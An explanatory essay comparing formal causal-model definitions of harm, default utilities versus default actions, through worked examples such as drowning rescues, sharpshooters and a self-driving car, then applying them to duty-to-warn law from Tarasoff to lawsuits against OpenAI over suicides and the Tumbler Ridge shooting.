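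If the patient has taken the medication for some time and become used to it, *Quantifying Harm* considers 0.5 a reasonable default. Withholding surgery then does no harm, while operating still has an expected harm of 0.01. The example is meant to capture the idea that nobody should risk a terrible outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. That is sensible advice for some patients, but surgery would improve this patient's life as much as before, and only the patient's habits have changed. If becoming used to an illness lowers the default, then the longer a doctor withholds a cure, the easier it becomes to say that withholding it does no harm.

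The same paper also allows the default to be a range. Suppose guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present costing between $15 and $20. A guest who brings nothing, or something cheaper, harms the child, and a guest who spends more than $20 benefits the child. Someone who could afford a $30 present but brings a $16 one does neither. If the default were a single threshold, every other outcome would count as a harm or a benefit, whereas a range allows ordinary conduct to count as neither, even when it could have been more generous.

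### Treatments 1 and 2 with survival as the default

*Quantifying Harm* applies the definition to treatments 1 and 2, with a cure as the default. Every death then falls below the default, so harm depends only on what caused the death. The paper concludes that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues put the figures at 0% and 10%.

We can reproduce most of this by counting deaths in the treatment model from the previous section. For each option, the table shows how many patients in 100 die, how many of those would have lived under at least one of the other two options, and how many the option harms on each definition:

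| Patients in every 100 | Withholding treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Die, but another option would have saved them | 46 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmed, if survival is the default utility | 46 | 16 | 20 |
| Harmed, if no treatment is the default action | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The figure of 46 is calculated from the model because *Quantifying Harm* gives no figure for withholding treatment. In each column, the first two rows differ by the same 4 patients. These patients cannot recover on their own, are resistant to treatment 1 and are allergic to treatment 2, so they die under every option. A but-for comparison therefore counts no harm to them, which is why it gives 16 for treatment 1. It would also give 16 for treatment 2.

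The published figure for treatment 2 is 20 because treatment 2 kills these 4 patients before the disease can. If we take the drug away but hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them, they live, so the drug counts as a cause of their deaths. After treatment 1, however, the disease kills them. Treatment 1 did not interfere with the disease, and according to *Quantifying Harm*, no fact we could hold fixed would let them live. The same reasoning applies when they receive no treatment.

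The two treatments differ only in these 4 patients. Without them, each option's harm would be its number of deaths minus the same 4, so ranking the options by harm would give the same order as ranking them by survival. Treatments 1 and 2 would then tie, and the doctors' preference for treatment 1 would be unexplained.

The separation also depends on a detail of the equations, which *Quantifying Harm* does not write out. Suppose that treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone but also sets off a fatal reaction in allergic patients. Each of the 4 patients died after treatment 1 and so never had the reaction. If we hold the absence of a reaction fixed and switch to treatment 2, the drug clears the disease and the patient lives. Treatment 1 would then count as a cause of all 20 deaths, and the treatments would tie again. To get 16 and 20, we have to assume that treatment 2 does nothing against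 the disease in patients allergic to it.

The result for withholding treatment is more secure. Changing only the default utility, from death to survival, raises the share of patients harmed by withholding treatment from 0% to 46%. When a patient dies after both treatments are withheld, the expected harm to that patient is 46/50, or 0.92, if the person withholding them is a doctor whose patients can expect to be cured, and 0 if it is a stranger whose patient has death as the default.

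But the doctor could have prevented 46 deaths only by knowing which drug suited each patient. Giving everyone treatment 1 would have prevented 30 of the 50 deaths, and giving everyone treatment 2 would have prevented 40. Richens and colleagues raise this objection about treatment 1, which counts as harming 16% of patients only because treatment 2 would have saved them. They say that researchers would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful to them, and that a comparison with the best possible action suits a doctor who can observe each patient's constitution. This is a good reason to doubt that treatment 1 harms anyone, but it is a weaker defence of a doctor who withheld both treatments, since either one would have saved most of the patients who died.

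*Quantifying Harm* objects to taking no treatment as the default because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. It adds that not treating would be preferable to treatment 2, contrary to established medical practice. The first claim is correct, but the second follows only if one minimises harm and gives no weight to benefits, whereas Richens and colleagues subtract harm from a measure of the patient's overall welfare.

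A default utility can be hard to notice when a model has only two levels of welfare. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's internal model of the world. It allows only two outcomes, labels one of them non-harmful, and compares a decision with a baseline decision that led to the non-harmful outcome. The label serves as a default utility and the baseline as a default action, so someone has to choose both before calculating harm.

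## Failed rescues and the presence of other agents

Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river. Veronica pulls her out by the arm but accidentally breaks it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who published this case in 1999, thinks the rescue harmed Betty because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking anything. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Joel Feinberg thought that when a rescuer does the same thing, the broken arm is not genuinely harmful, because the benefit of the rescue outweighs it.

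For Beckers and colleagues, the answer depends on which actions the model includes and what the default is. Suppose that Veronica could have stayed on the bank, pulled Betty out roughly (as she did) or pulled her out carefully. Betty would then have drowned, survived with a broken arm or survived unhurt. If we give these outcomes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, the harm of staying on the bank and of the rough rescue depends on Betty's default utility as follows:

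| Default utility | Harm of not rescuing | Harm of the rough rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Drowned (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Saved with a broken arm (0.9) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Saved unhurt (1) | 1 | 0.1 |

Shiffrin's verdict requires the highest default. Feinberg's is consistent with either of the other two, but only one of them implies that Veronica would have harmed Betty by leaving her in the water.

Default actions give the same table, because each of the three default utilities is what one of Veronica's options would have led to.

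Beckers and colleagues call a default of drowning "quite defensible", because Betty would presumably care only about getting out alive. But this is a better reason for a default of 0.9, since it makes a broken arm acceptable to her and drowning unacceptable. A default of drowning also implies that Veronica would have done no harm by watching Betty die, even if saving her had been easy.

People might also reasonably disagree about whether Veronica could have pulled Betty out unhurt. If she could not, the rough rescue did no harm under any default. With a default utility of 1, Betty still ends up below the default, but Veronica could not have done anything better for her. With a default action, the default must be either the rough rescue or staying on the bank, and neither is better for Betty than the rough rescue. Staying on the bank still does harm of 0.9, unless drowning is the default utility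 or staying on the bank is the default action.

### A golf club that would have deterred a robber

Default actions and default utilities can lead to different conclusions about who did harm when more than one person could have helped. Suppose a lifeguard and a passer-by both watch Betty drown, and either could have saved her. With default actions, we can expect the lifeguard to rescue her without expecting the passer-by to, so that only the lifeguard harmed her. But Betty has only one default utility, so either both of them harmed her (if it is above 0) or neither did (if it is 0). The doctor and the stranger in the earlier sections could have different default utilities only because each was at the bedside in a separate version of the story.

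Richens and colleagues base an objection on a case with this feature. Alice can give Bob a golf club, but has no obligation to do so. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob, and would not dare to if he were holding a club. Alice keeps the club and Eve robs Bob. Let A = 1 if Alice gives Bob the club and E = 1 if Eve robs him. Then

E = 1 − A.

As in the earlier golf clubs case, suppose Bob's utility is 0.6 if he has the club and 0.5 if he does not, provided nobody robs him. If Eve robs him, his utility is 0.2.

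Alice's default action is to keep the club, which she did, so she did no harm. Eve's default action is not to rob Bob, which would have left him at 0.5 instead of 0.2, so she did harm of 0.3.

To count the robbery as harm using a default utility, we have to set Bob's default above 0.2. But he would also have been better off if Alice had given him the club, so she harmed him too. The table gives the amounts, using the measure from *Quantifying Harm*:

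| Point of comparison | Harm done by Alice | Harm done by Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Default actions: keep the club, do not rob | 0 | 0.3 |
| Default utility of 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Default utility of 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Default utility of 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The natural default utility is 0.5, which is what Bob has without the club if nobody robs him. With that default, Alice and Eve did equal harm, because the extra 0.1 Bob would have got from owning the club is above the default and doesn't count. If Bob could expect the club, as the loyal caddy could, his default would be 0.6. Alice would then have done more harm than Eve, because Alice had already kept the club by the time Eve had to choose, and the most Eve could do for Bob was to leave him at 0.5.

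Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context, so any default that makes Eve's robbery harmful also makes Alice's omission harmful.

Beckers and colleagues accept this result but reply that causing someone to lack golf clubs is very different from causing them to be robbed. Bob's default is the same whether or not Eve is around, but only the robbery takes him below it. They also point out that Alice's obligations are the same in both cases. If her obligations set the default action, her omission does no harm in either case, however badly things turn out for Bob.

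This explains why Bob suffered harm in one case and not the other, but not why we should say that Alice harmed him. Klocksiem's defence of the counterfactual comparative account distinguishes between harm occurring and a particular agent doing it. We could then say that Bob suffered harm and that Eve, but not Alice, did it. The distinction is disputed, and *Doing Harm* raises three sets of problems for Klocksiem's use of it. Beckers and colleagues' definition doesn't allow this distinction, because anyone whose conduct meets its two conditions counts as having harmed the person.

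### When someone else would have done the same

A but-for comparison can miss a cause when another agent is ready to do the same damage. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so a but-for comparison implies that Alice did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues give a military example, in which a drone mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel group's camp and bombs it. The drone still seems to have harmed the refugees, even though the rebels were about to kill them all anyway.

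To get the right verdict, Beckers and colleagues use contingencies, which are facts that we hold at their actual values while changing the action. Eve did not actually rob Bob. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Alice had not robbed him either, Bob would still have his clubs, so Alice's robbery caused his loss. On this view, an action rather than some alternative causes an outcome if we can hold some set of actual facts fixed so that switching to the alternative changes the outcome.

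Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm, which counts an action's effects only along chosen causal routes. Alice's robbery affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by stopping Eve from taking them. To calculate the direct harm, we suppose that Alice takes her default action of not robbing Bob, but that Eve responds as if Alice had robbed him. Eve leaves Bob alone, so he keeps his clubs. If having the clubs is worth 1 to him, the direct harm is 1. The total harm, which includes both routes, is 0.

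In this case, the two methods involve the same calculation. But Beckers and colleagues accept any contingency that shows the action to be a cause, while Richens and colleagues require the user to say which routes count. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the user another way to tailor the result, and they argue that there should be a principled method for choosing the routes.

Two examples from Richens and colleagues show how much depends on that choice. In the first, Alice notices that Eve is about to steal all of Bob's $2, so she steals $1 from him first. Eve then gives up. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

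Both stories have the same equations, and we can give both a utility of 2 if nobody interferes with Bob, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. The direct harm is then 1 in both stories, and the total harm is 0 because Eve would otherwise have left Bob worse off. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, so they conclude that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. Their reason is that she fired because of what Eve would have done. But Alice also robbed Bob because of Eve. The clearer difference is that she shot Bob to spare him something worse and robbed him for her own gain, and neither the equations nor the utilities include her motives.

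Automated systems often affect people through what someone else does, so choosing which causal routes to count will be a common problem. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) discusses a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient over time. It proposes a systematic way to break down the total effect of one agent's action on the patient's outcome. Such a breakdown could show how much of the assistant's effect came through the clinician's later decisions. Someone would still have to decide whether to count that part as harm by the assistant.

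### The drowning soldier

When a rescue would have failed anyway, contingencies can produce a verdict that seems wrong. In a case from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer on the bank has a responsibility to help him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. Sharpshooter 1 will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and sharpshooter 2 will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and sharpshooter 2 kills the soldier.

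Let R mean that the officer attempts a rescue, S₁ and S₂ that the corresponding sharpshooter fires, and D that the soldier dies. The equations are

S₁ = R

S₂ = not R

D = not (R and not S₁ and not S₂).

The soldier survives only if the officer attempts a rescue and neither sharpshooter fires. Surviving has a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0.

Since the officer has a duty to help, his default action is to attempt a rescue. If he had tried, sharpshooter 1 would have killed the soldier. The soldier dies in both cases, so by the default-action definition the officer did no harm. Alice did no harm by keeping her golf club because that was her default action, whereas the officer didn't perform his default action and did no harm only because the rescue attempt would have failed.

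The default-utility definition gives the opposite verdict if we can find a contingency under which a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier. In fact sharpshooter 1 did not fire and sharpshooter 2 did. We can hold either of these facts fixed, or both, or neither:

| Held fixed while the officer attempts a rescue | Sharpshooter 1 | Sharpshooter 2 | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fires | does not fire | dies |
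| Sharpshooter 1 does not fire | does not fire | does not fire | lives |
| Sharpshooter 2 fires | fires | fires | dies |
| Both of these facts | does not fire | fires | dies |

The officer's decision counts as a cause of the soldier's death if the soldier lives under even one contingency, and he does when we hold fixed that sharpshooter 1 does not fire. The officer therefore harmed the soldier if the default utility is above 0. If the default is survival, the harm is 1, the same as if the officer had let the soldier drown in a river with no enemies nearby.

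This verdict is hard to accept because the situation in which the soldier lives combines two facts that could not both be true. Sharpshooter 1 holds fire because there was no rescue attempt, and sharpshooter 2 because there was one. Richens and colleagues say that the officer failed to benefit the soldier rather than harming him. Even that seems to overstate the officer's options, since nothing he could have done would have benefited the soldier.

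Path-specific harm can also be 1, if we exclude only the route through sharpshooter 1. Richens and colleagues see no reason to calculate it. They report a total harm of 0, as in the first row of the table, and a direct harm of 0, as in the last row, where we hold both sharpshooters' actions fixed.

The stricter version of the default-utility definition, "strict harm", does not clear the officer either, since a rescue attempt would not have left the soldier any worse off. Beckers and colleagues accept a similar result when someone must choose which of two children will live. Suppose that both choices are equally bad and the person saves child 1. If we hold fixed that child 1 lives but change the choice to saving child 2, both children live. Saving child 1 therefore counts as strict harm, although nobody could have saved both.

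Other agents also make it harder to check for harm. With two sharpshooters there are four combinations of facts to hold fixed, but with 20 other agents there would be more than a million. Richens and colleagues regard this as a serious practical limitation. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in the worst case, but expect many real policy questions to need only a few variables.

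Richens and colleagues make a mistake in presenting the case. They argue that the default utility must be above 0 because sharpshooter 2 clearly harmed the soldier. But in their equations, the soldier dies whenever no one attempts a rescue, whether or not sharpshooter 2 fires. The shot therefore makes no difference, even if we use contingencies, so sharpshooter 2 did no harm on either definition.

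To fix this, we can distinguish death by shooting from death by drowning and add that a soldier who is shot dies before he can drown. If we hold fixed that he did not drown, he would have lived without the shot, so sharpshooter 2 did cause his death. The default-action definition can reach the same verdict by excluding the route through which the shot prevented the drowning. These changes don't affect either definition's verdict on the officer, so the objection still applies.

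### Is the problem with harm or with causation?

Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler version of the soldier's case. Two soldiers are waiting for an officer to tell them whether to shoot a potential enemy. One is loyal, but the other is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer orders, so one of them will shoot either way.

If the officer gives the order to shoot, the loyal soldier fires and the spy does not. If we remove the order and hold fixed that the spy does not fire, the victim lives, so the order caused the death. If the officer gives no order, the spy fires and the loyal soldier does not. If we add the order and hold fixed that the loyal soldier does not fire, the victim again lives, so the lack of an order caused the death. The two decisions are symmetric in the equations, but Beckers and colleagues say it is much less plausible to call the officer a cause of the death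 when he gave no order.

They set this problem aside because they regard it as one for theories of causation in general. They are right that the choice of default utility doesn't create it, since their definition of causation would give the same result even if nobody were asking about harm. But harm on their account is partly a matter of causation, so anyone who uses their definition of harm will also get the mistakes about causes. Knowing that the error began in the definition of causation would not help a hospital or a court decide whether the officer harmed the soldier.

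They mention that a common remedy is to add norms to the analysis of causation. Giving an order to shoot and not giving one differ normatively, which could explain why we treat only the order as a cause. It isn't clear that this would help with the drowning soldier. The officer violated a norm by staying on the bank, so a rule that favours norm violations as causes would make his omission look more like a cause of the death. The remedy would need to account for both the officer's duty to attempt the rescue and the fact that it could not have succeeded.

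### Harm and blame

Beckers and colleagues reply more broadly that harm is morally neutral. A forest fire, for example, can harm people even though nobody blames it. They think Richens and colleagues often confuse judgments about harm with judgments about blame and responsibility. On this view, we can say that Alice harmed Bob by keeping her golf club without suggesting that she did anything wrong, since she had no obligation to give it to him and did not know about Eve.

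The reply also covers a case in which another agent repairs the damage. Suppose Bob has $100 and Alice steals $50 from him. His colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. (Richens and colleagues use different amounts.) If Bob's default is $100, he ends up at the default, so the theft did no harm. To count the theft as a $50 harm, we would need a default of at least $150, which is more than Bob started with or had any reason to expect.

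The total harm is also 0 if Alice's default action is not to steal, because Eve would then have given Bob nothing and he would still have $100. To get a harm of $50, Richens and colleagues leave out the effect of the theft that runs through Eve's gift. They say stealing is harmful whether or not someone else reimburses the victim, and that we may want to punish Alice in proportion to the harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that this reasoning makes sense only if harm is something close to blame.

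They are right that Alice's theft can be wrong even if Bob ends up no worse off. But some of the disagreement seems to be about when to measure his welfare. Between the theft and the gift, he was $50 below his default, and he would not have been if Alice had left his money alone. If we take the outcome to be his situation at that time, the theft harmed him on both definitions, without any appeal to blame. Eve's gift then made up for a harm that had already occurred.

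The claim that the default-utility definition is morally neutral is also only partly true. The definition does not depend on whether the agent did wrong, and it can apply to fires as well as to people. But its conclusion that Batman does not harm Robin depends on Robin not being entitled to the golf clubs, and whether someone is entitled to something is a moral judgment, even if it concerns the person affected and not the agent.

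Separating harm from blame also leaves much for a theory of blame to explain. If Alice and Eve harmed Bob equally, the harm verdict gives no reason to hold Eve responsible but not Alice. *Quantifying Harm* acknowledges the need for an account that combines harm and blame into a full theory of moral responsibility, but does not provide one. Default actions partly meet this need, since the choice of default can reflect the different obligations of Alice and Eve. Even then, harm and blame can differ. The officer did no harm by that definition, yet he may deserve blame for not trying, especially if he knew nothing about the sharpshooters.

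*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers a similar case in which three agents all vote to kill a cat, and none of them could have saved it by voting differently. The paper says most people would still hold all three responsible. Its explanation is that none of them made their best effort to save the cat, which would have been to vote to spare it. An action is a best effort if no alternative is at least as good whatever the other agents do and better in some cases.

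Suppose that three people vote to kill the cat and two votes are enough. If the default action is voting to spare the cat, no single voter harmed it, since the other two votes would have killed it anyway. If the default utility is that of the cat surviving, again no single voter harmed it, although any two of them together did. The default-utility definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier but no individual voter harmed the cat, even though neither the officer nor any voter could have prevented the death alone.

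The idea of a best effort seems to fit the officer too. If he stays on the bank, the soldier dies whatever the sharpshooters do, but if he attempts a rescue, the soldier lives as long as neither of them fires. However, according to the paper, it is unclear what a best effort would be when agents act one after another, as they do at the river. For such cases the paper has another test, under which an agent is responsible for "seeing to" a harm if their action removed the last possibility of avoiding it. Whether the officer meets this test depends on whether we regard sharpshooter 1 as certain to fire at any rescue attempt. If we do, the officer had no possibility left to remove. But if sharpshooter 1 could have chosen to hold fire, the officer removed the soldier's last chance by staying on the bank.

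## Failure to warn and the list of available actions

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it, either the person in danger or another person who can help. So when an assistant fails to warn, any loss also depends on a human choice, unlike the loss when a doctor withholds a drug.

### An assistant that can warn or stay silent

Suppose an assistant reads a user's messages and can either warn about a possible scam or stay silent. The numbers that follow are invented. There is a real hazard 20% of the time, and a user who takes no precaution against it falls from a utility of 1 to 0. If warned, 70% of users take a precaution that avoids the whole loss, and the rest ignore the warning. When there is no hazard, a warning costs the user 0.1 in needless alarm. This gives three groups:

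| Users in every 100 | Situation | Utility if the assistant is silent | Utility if it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | No hazard | 1 | 0.9 |
| 14 | Hazard, would heed a warning | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Hazard, would ignore a warning | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility is 0.80 if the assistant stays silent and 0.86 if it warns, so warning is better on average.

If the default action is silence, warning has an expected benefit of 0.14 and an expected harm of 0.08, from the 80 needless alarms, while silence does no harm. If the default is to warn, silence has an expected harm of 0.14 and warning does no harm. So when silence is the default, warning is the better action but also the only one that can do harm, and an agent that gives harm extra weight may decide not to warn.

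With a default utility, either action can still count as harmful. If users can expect to be safe and undisturbed, the default is 1, and the measure from *Quantifying Harm* gives an expected harm of 0.08 for warning and 0.14 for silence. If they can expect to be safe but should put up with an occasional false alarm, the default is 0.9. Warning then does no harm, while silence still has an expected harm of 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.126. The second default seems closer to how people think about smoke detectors and calls from the bank.

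### Why warnings are peculiar

Suppose the assistant stayed silent and a user lost everything. If the default was to warn, the harm to that user is 14/20, or 0.7, the chance that the user would have heeded a warning. Evidence about the user can change this figure, up to 1 for someone who always follows such warnings or down to 0 for someone who never does.

This makes sense as a judgment about how much worse off the silence left each user, but it has the awkward consequence that the more careless a person seems, the less harm an assistant does by not warning them. The person also loses the chance to show that they would have listened this time.

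A useful verdict on warnings has to include what people would have done in response. One might object that the user's choices are the user's own responsibility and should not count towards the assistant's harm. The path-specific version of the default-action definition can exclude those choices, because it counts only chosen causal routes. If we leave out the route through the user's precautions, we suppose that the user would have behaved the same way with or without a warning. Silence then does no harm, even when the default is to warn, and warning has no benefit. But against a default of silence, warning still does 0.08 of harm through needless alarm, its only remaining effect.

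If the default is to warn, the expected harm of silence depends on what the assistant knows. It is 0.14 before the assistant examines the messages and rises to 0.7 if it examines them and finds a scam. But the harm to a user who has already suffered the loss is 0.7 whether or not the assistant knew, because that user must have faced a real hazard. To say that silence harmed the user only if the assistant knew, we would have to change the default from silence to warning when the assistant found the scam.

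Many people would probably accept that change. We expect a friend to warn us about thin ice only if the friend knows about it. But if only knowledge makes warning the default, an assistant that never checks for scams can never do harm by staying silent about them. A default utility avoids this result, because the safety a user is entitled to need not depend on what the assistant knows. The difficulty then moves to the list of available actions, because we have to decide whether an assistant that hadn't noticed the scam was able to warn about it.

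### A car that does not alert its driver

Beckers and colleagues use a self-driving car to show how much the list of available actions matters. Under the design standard they assume, the driver need not watch the road and has 10 seconds to take over after an alert. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. Without alerting the driver, Bob, it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back unhurt.

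The utility is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle. The default utility is 1 throughout. Suppose first that the manufacturer has programmed only two options for this situation, steering into the fence or not intervening.

Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default, as H1 requires. H2 requires that steering caused this outcome rather than a better one. Without the steering, the car would have hit the other vehicle, which would have been worse for Bob. But if we remove the steering while holding fixed that the car did not hit the other vehicle, Bob is unhurt. H2 therefore holds too, and the car harmed him.

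The comparison that establishes H2 is as artificial as the one used to conclude that the officer harmed the drowning soldier, because the car missed the other vehicle only by steering into the fence. H3, the extra condition for strict harm, deals with this by holding nothing fixed, and it fails if the alternative would have left the person worse off. Here the alternative leads to a utility of 0, which is below the actual 0.5, so H3 fails. The manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but was justified, since not intervening would have been strict harm.

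H3 could not help the officer because the soldier either lived or died, and H3 can make a difference only when there are at least three levels of welfare. The alternative has to look worse than what actually happened, but better once we hold some fact fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect this combination to be rare.

Now we add a third option, alerting Bob, and assume he is right about his driving. An alert would then have led to a utility of 1, and we can show this without holding any facts fixed. H2 and H3 both hold for this comparison, so steering into the fence was strict harm.

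| Options on the list | What makes steering a cause of the injury | What would really have happened | Verdict on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer, do not intervene | Not intervening, with the collision ruled out | Collision (0) | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Steer, do not intervene, alert Bob | Alerting Bob | Bob unhurt (1) | Strict harm |

The default utility, the crash and the injury are the same in both rows, so the added option alone changes the verdict. The result of a plain but-for comparison changes even more, from no harm to harm. The measure from *Quantifying Harm* gives 0.5 both times because it counts any better outcome that the agent's conduct prevented, including one that depends on holding the collision off. That figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the car had a better option.

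The default-action definition also depends on the list of available actions. If the default is not to intervene, steering caused no harm and produced a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert Bob, steering caused a harm of 0.5, but alerting him can hardly be the default for a car that has no way to do it.

### Who decides what is on the list

The manufacturer chose the car's two options, so if a missing option always excuses the car, a manufacturer can avoid a verdict of strict harm by leaving out the alert. One answer is to judge the manufacturer separately. It could have included an alert when it designed the car, so that option belongs on the manufacturer's list of available actions even if it is missing from the car's.

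Another example from Beckers and colleagues supports separating what an agent could do from what it was disposed to do. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. Beckers and colleagues conclude that spraying one eye did harm, because they compare it with every option in the model, including leaving Batman alone, which was still possible despite the Joker's determination to hurt him. Comparing it only with what the Joker would otherwise have done would lead to the conclusion that it did no harm.

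A design decision is harder to set aside than a disposition, because the finished car cannot alert anyone. But the people who made that decision can be asked what else they could have built. The list of designs can also become too long. If it includes every car an engineer could imagine, almost any injury will count as harm.

Bob's claim about his driving also needs checking. The 10-second standard has to suit drivers in general, while his complaint is about what he would have done. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 30% of alerted drivers would avoid any injury and the rest would hit the stationary vehicle. Alerting the driver then has an expected utility of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the fence. The manufacturer therefore has a good reason not to rely on drivers, even though the car may have strictly harmed Bob if he is one of the 30%.

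But the car might have been able to alert Bob at once and then steer into the fence at the last moment if he did not react. If so, and if the delay made the crash no worse, the expected utility would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is higher than for either of the other options. An investigator who considered only steering into the fence immediately or just alerting Bob would approve the car's decision and miss the better design.

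### Therapists and the duty to warn

Courts were deciding when someone is at fault for staying silent long before AI assistants existed. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. According to the complaint, a patient told his therapist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman whom the therapist could readily have identified. The campus police briefly detained the patient at the therapist's request, then released him. He later killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and nobody had warned her or her parents.

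Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The court made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court decided only that the parents could pursue such a claim, and the parties later settled.

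Under the default-action definition, the general rule makes silence the default, but the therapist's relationship with the patient changes the default to reasonable protection. The list of options also mattered, because the therapist had already told the campus police and the parents' complaint was that he had not taken a further step. Since the duty also covers what a therapist "should determine", a therapist cannot avoid it by not paying attention. This partly answers the worry about an assistant that never checks for scams.

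The defendants objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and would have to break confidences to warn people who were in no danger. A dissenting judge feared that the duty would discourage treatment and so lead to more violence. These harms are much greater than the brief annoyance in the assistant example, and some fall on people who have not yet sought help. In that example, silence becomes the better policy if the harm from a needless alarm rises from 0.1 to above 0.175. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

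### Warning users and alerting their families

In lawsuits against AI companies, "failure to warn" can mean not telling users that a product is dangerous or not telling someone else that a user is in danger. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for failure to warn under both product liability and negligence. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT knew of four earlier suicide attempts, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI for failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

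In claims about warnings to users, the default is a company that supplies the product with an adequate warning. These claims also depend on how the user would have responded to the warning. In a suit over the death of a user named Shamblin, summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs allege that adequate warnings would have made the user more sceptical, prompted help from other people and prevented the death. This allegation concerns the chance that a warning works, which the assistant example assumed to be 70%. That chance might be high for a specific warning during a crisis and very low for a general notice that users accept when they open an account.

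The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, complain of a different failure to warn. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegations that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it notified neither them nor the authorities. Their default is that someone alerts the parents when a child says such a thing. Whether the failure to alert them did harm then depends on what they would have done, and it is easier to believe that they would have acted than that a user in distress would have heeded a notice. If the default were instead to keep every conversation private, not alerting them would do no harm, even if they would certainly have acted.

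These are all allegations. A causal model can support only a conditional verdict until a court establishes what each user said, how ChatGPT replied and whether a warning would have changed anything.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI has confirmed that it identified and banned an account connected with her in June 2025, and that a second account remained active. It did not report her activity to the police before the attack, as Global News reports in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has apologised for this.

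The plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged the account for gun violence and attack planning, that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled the team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that one of the executives named in the suits took part in the decision. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims* (2026) reports that the company says it did not contact the police because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

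OpenAI had at least three options in June 2025:

- leave the account open
- close the account
- close the account and tell the police

If the first two options were the only ones, closing the account would look like the safe choice. The third option, telling the police, raises the question of whether that should be the default. The plaintiffs assume it should be, at least once the company's own reviewers consider a threat credible. OpenAI assumes the default is to follow its threshold. On that default, not telling the police did no harm if the case really fell below the threshold, even if the threshold was far too high. Likewise, if the hospital's own program is the default, the hospital does no harm when the program misses a tumour.

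According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to share personal data with government authorities to protect the public, but let the company decide whether to call the police. The policy is good evidence that telling the police was an available action, but no evidence that anyone was entitled to expect it.

The government of British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy", according to its complaint as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. If the default was to call, and death counts as 0 and survival as 1, the expected harm to each victim is the chance that the police would have prevented that victim's death. "Could have prevented" implies only that this chance was above zero. If it was 20%, the expected harm is 0.2. The formula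 counts that as a substantial harm, but a civil court might reject the claim because it normally asks whether something is more likely than not.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss 41 lawsuits. The company argues that the shooter's use of ChatGPT fell from an average of about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If correct, this weakens the claim that the company knew what she was planning. It doesn't show how likely the police were to prevent the attack, because they might have learned things from a visit that weren't in the messages.

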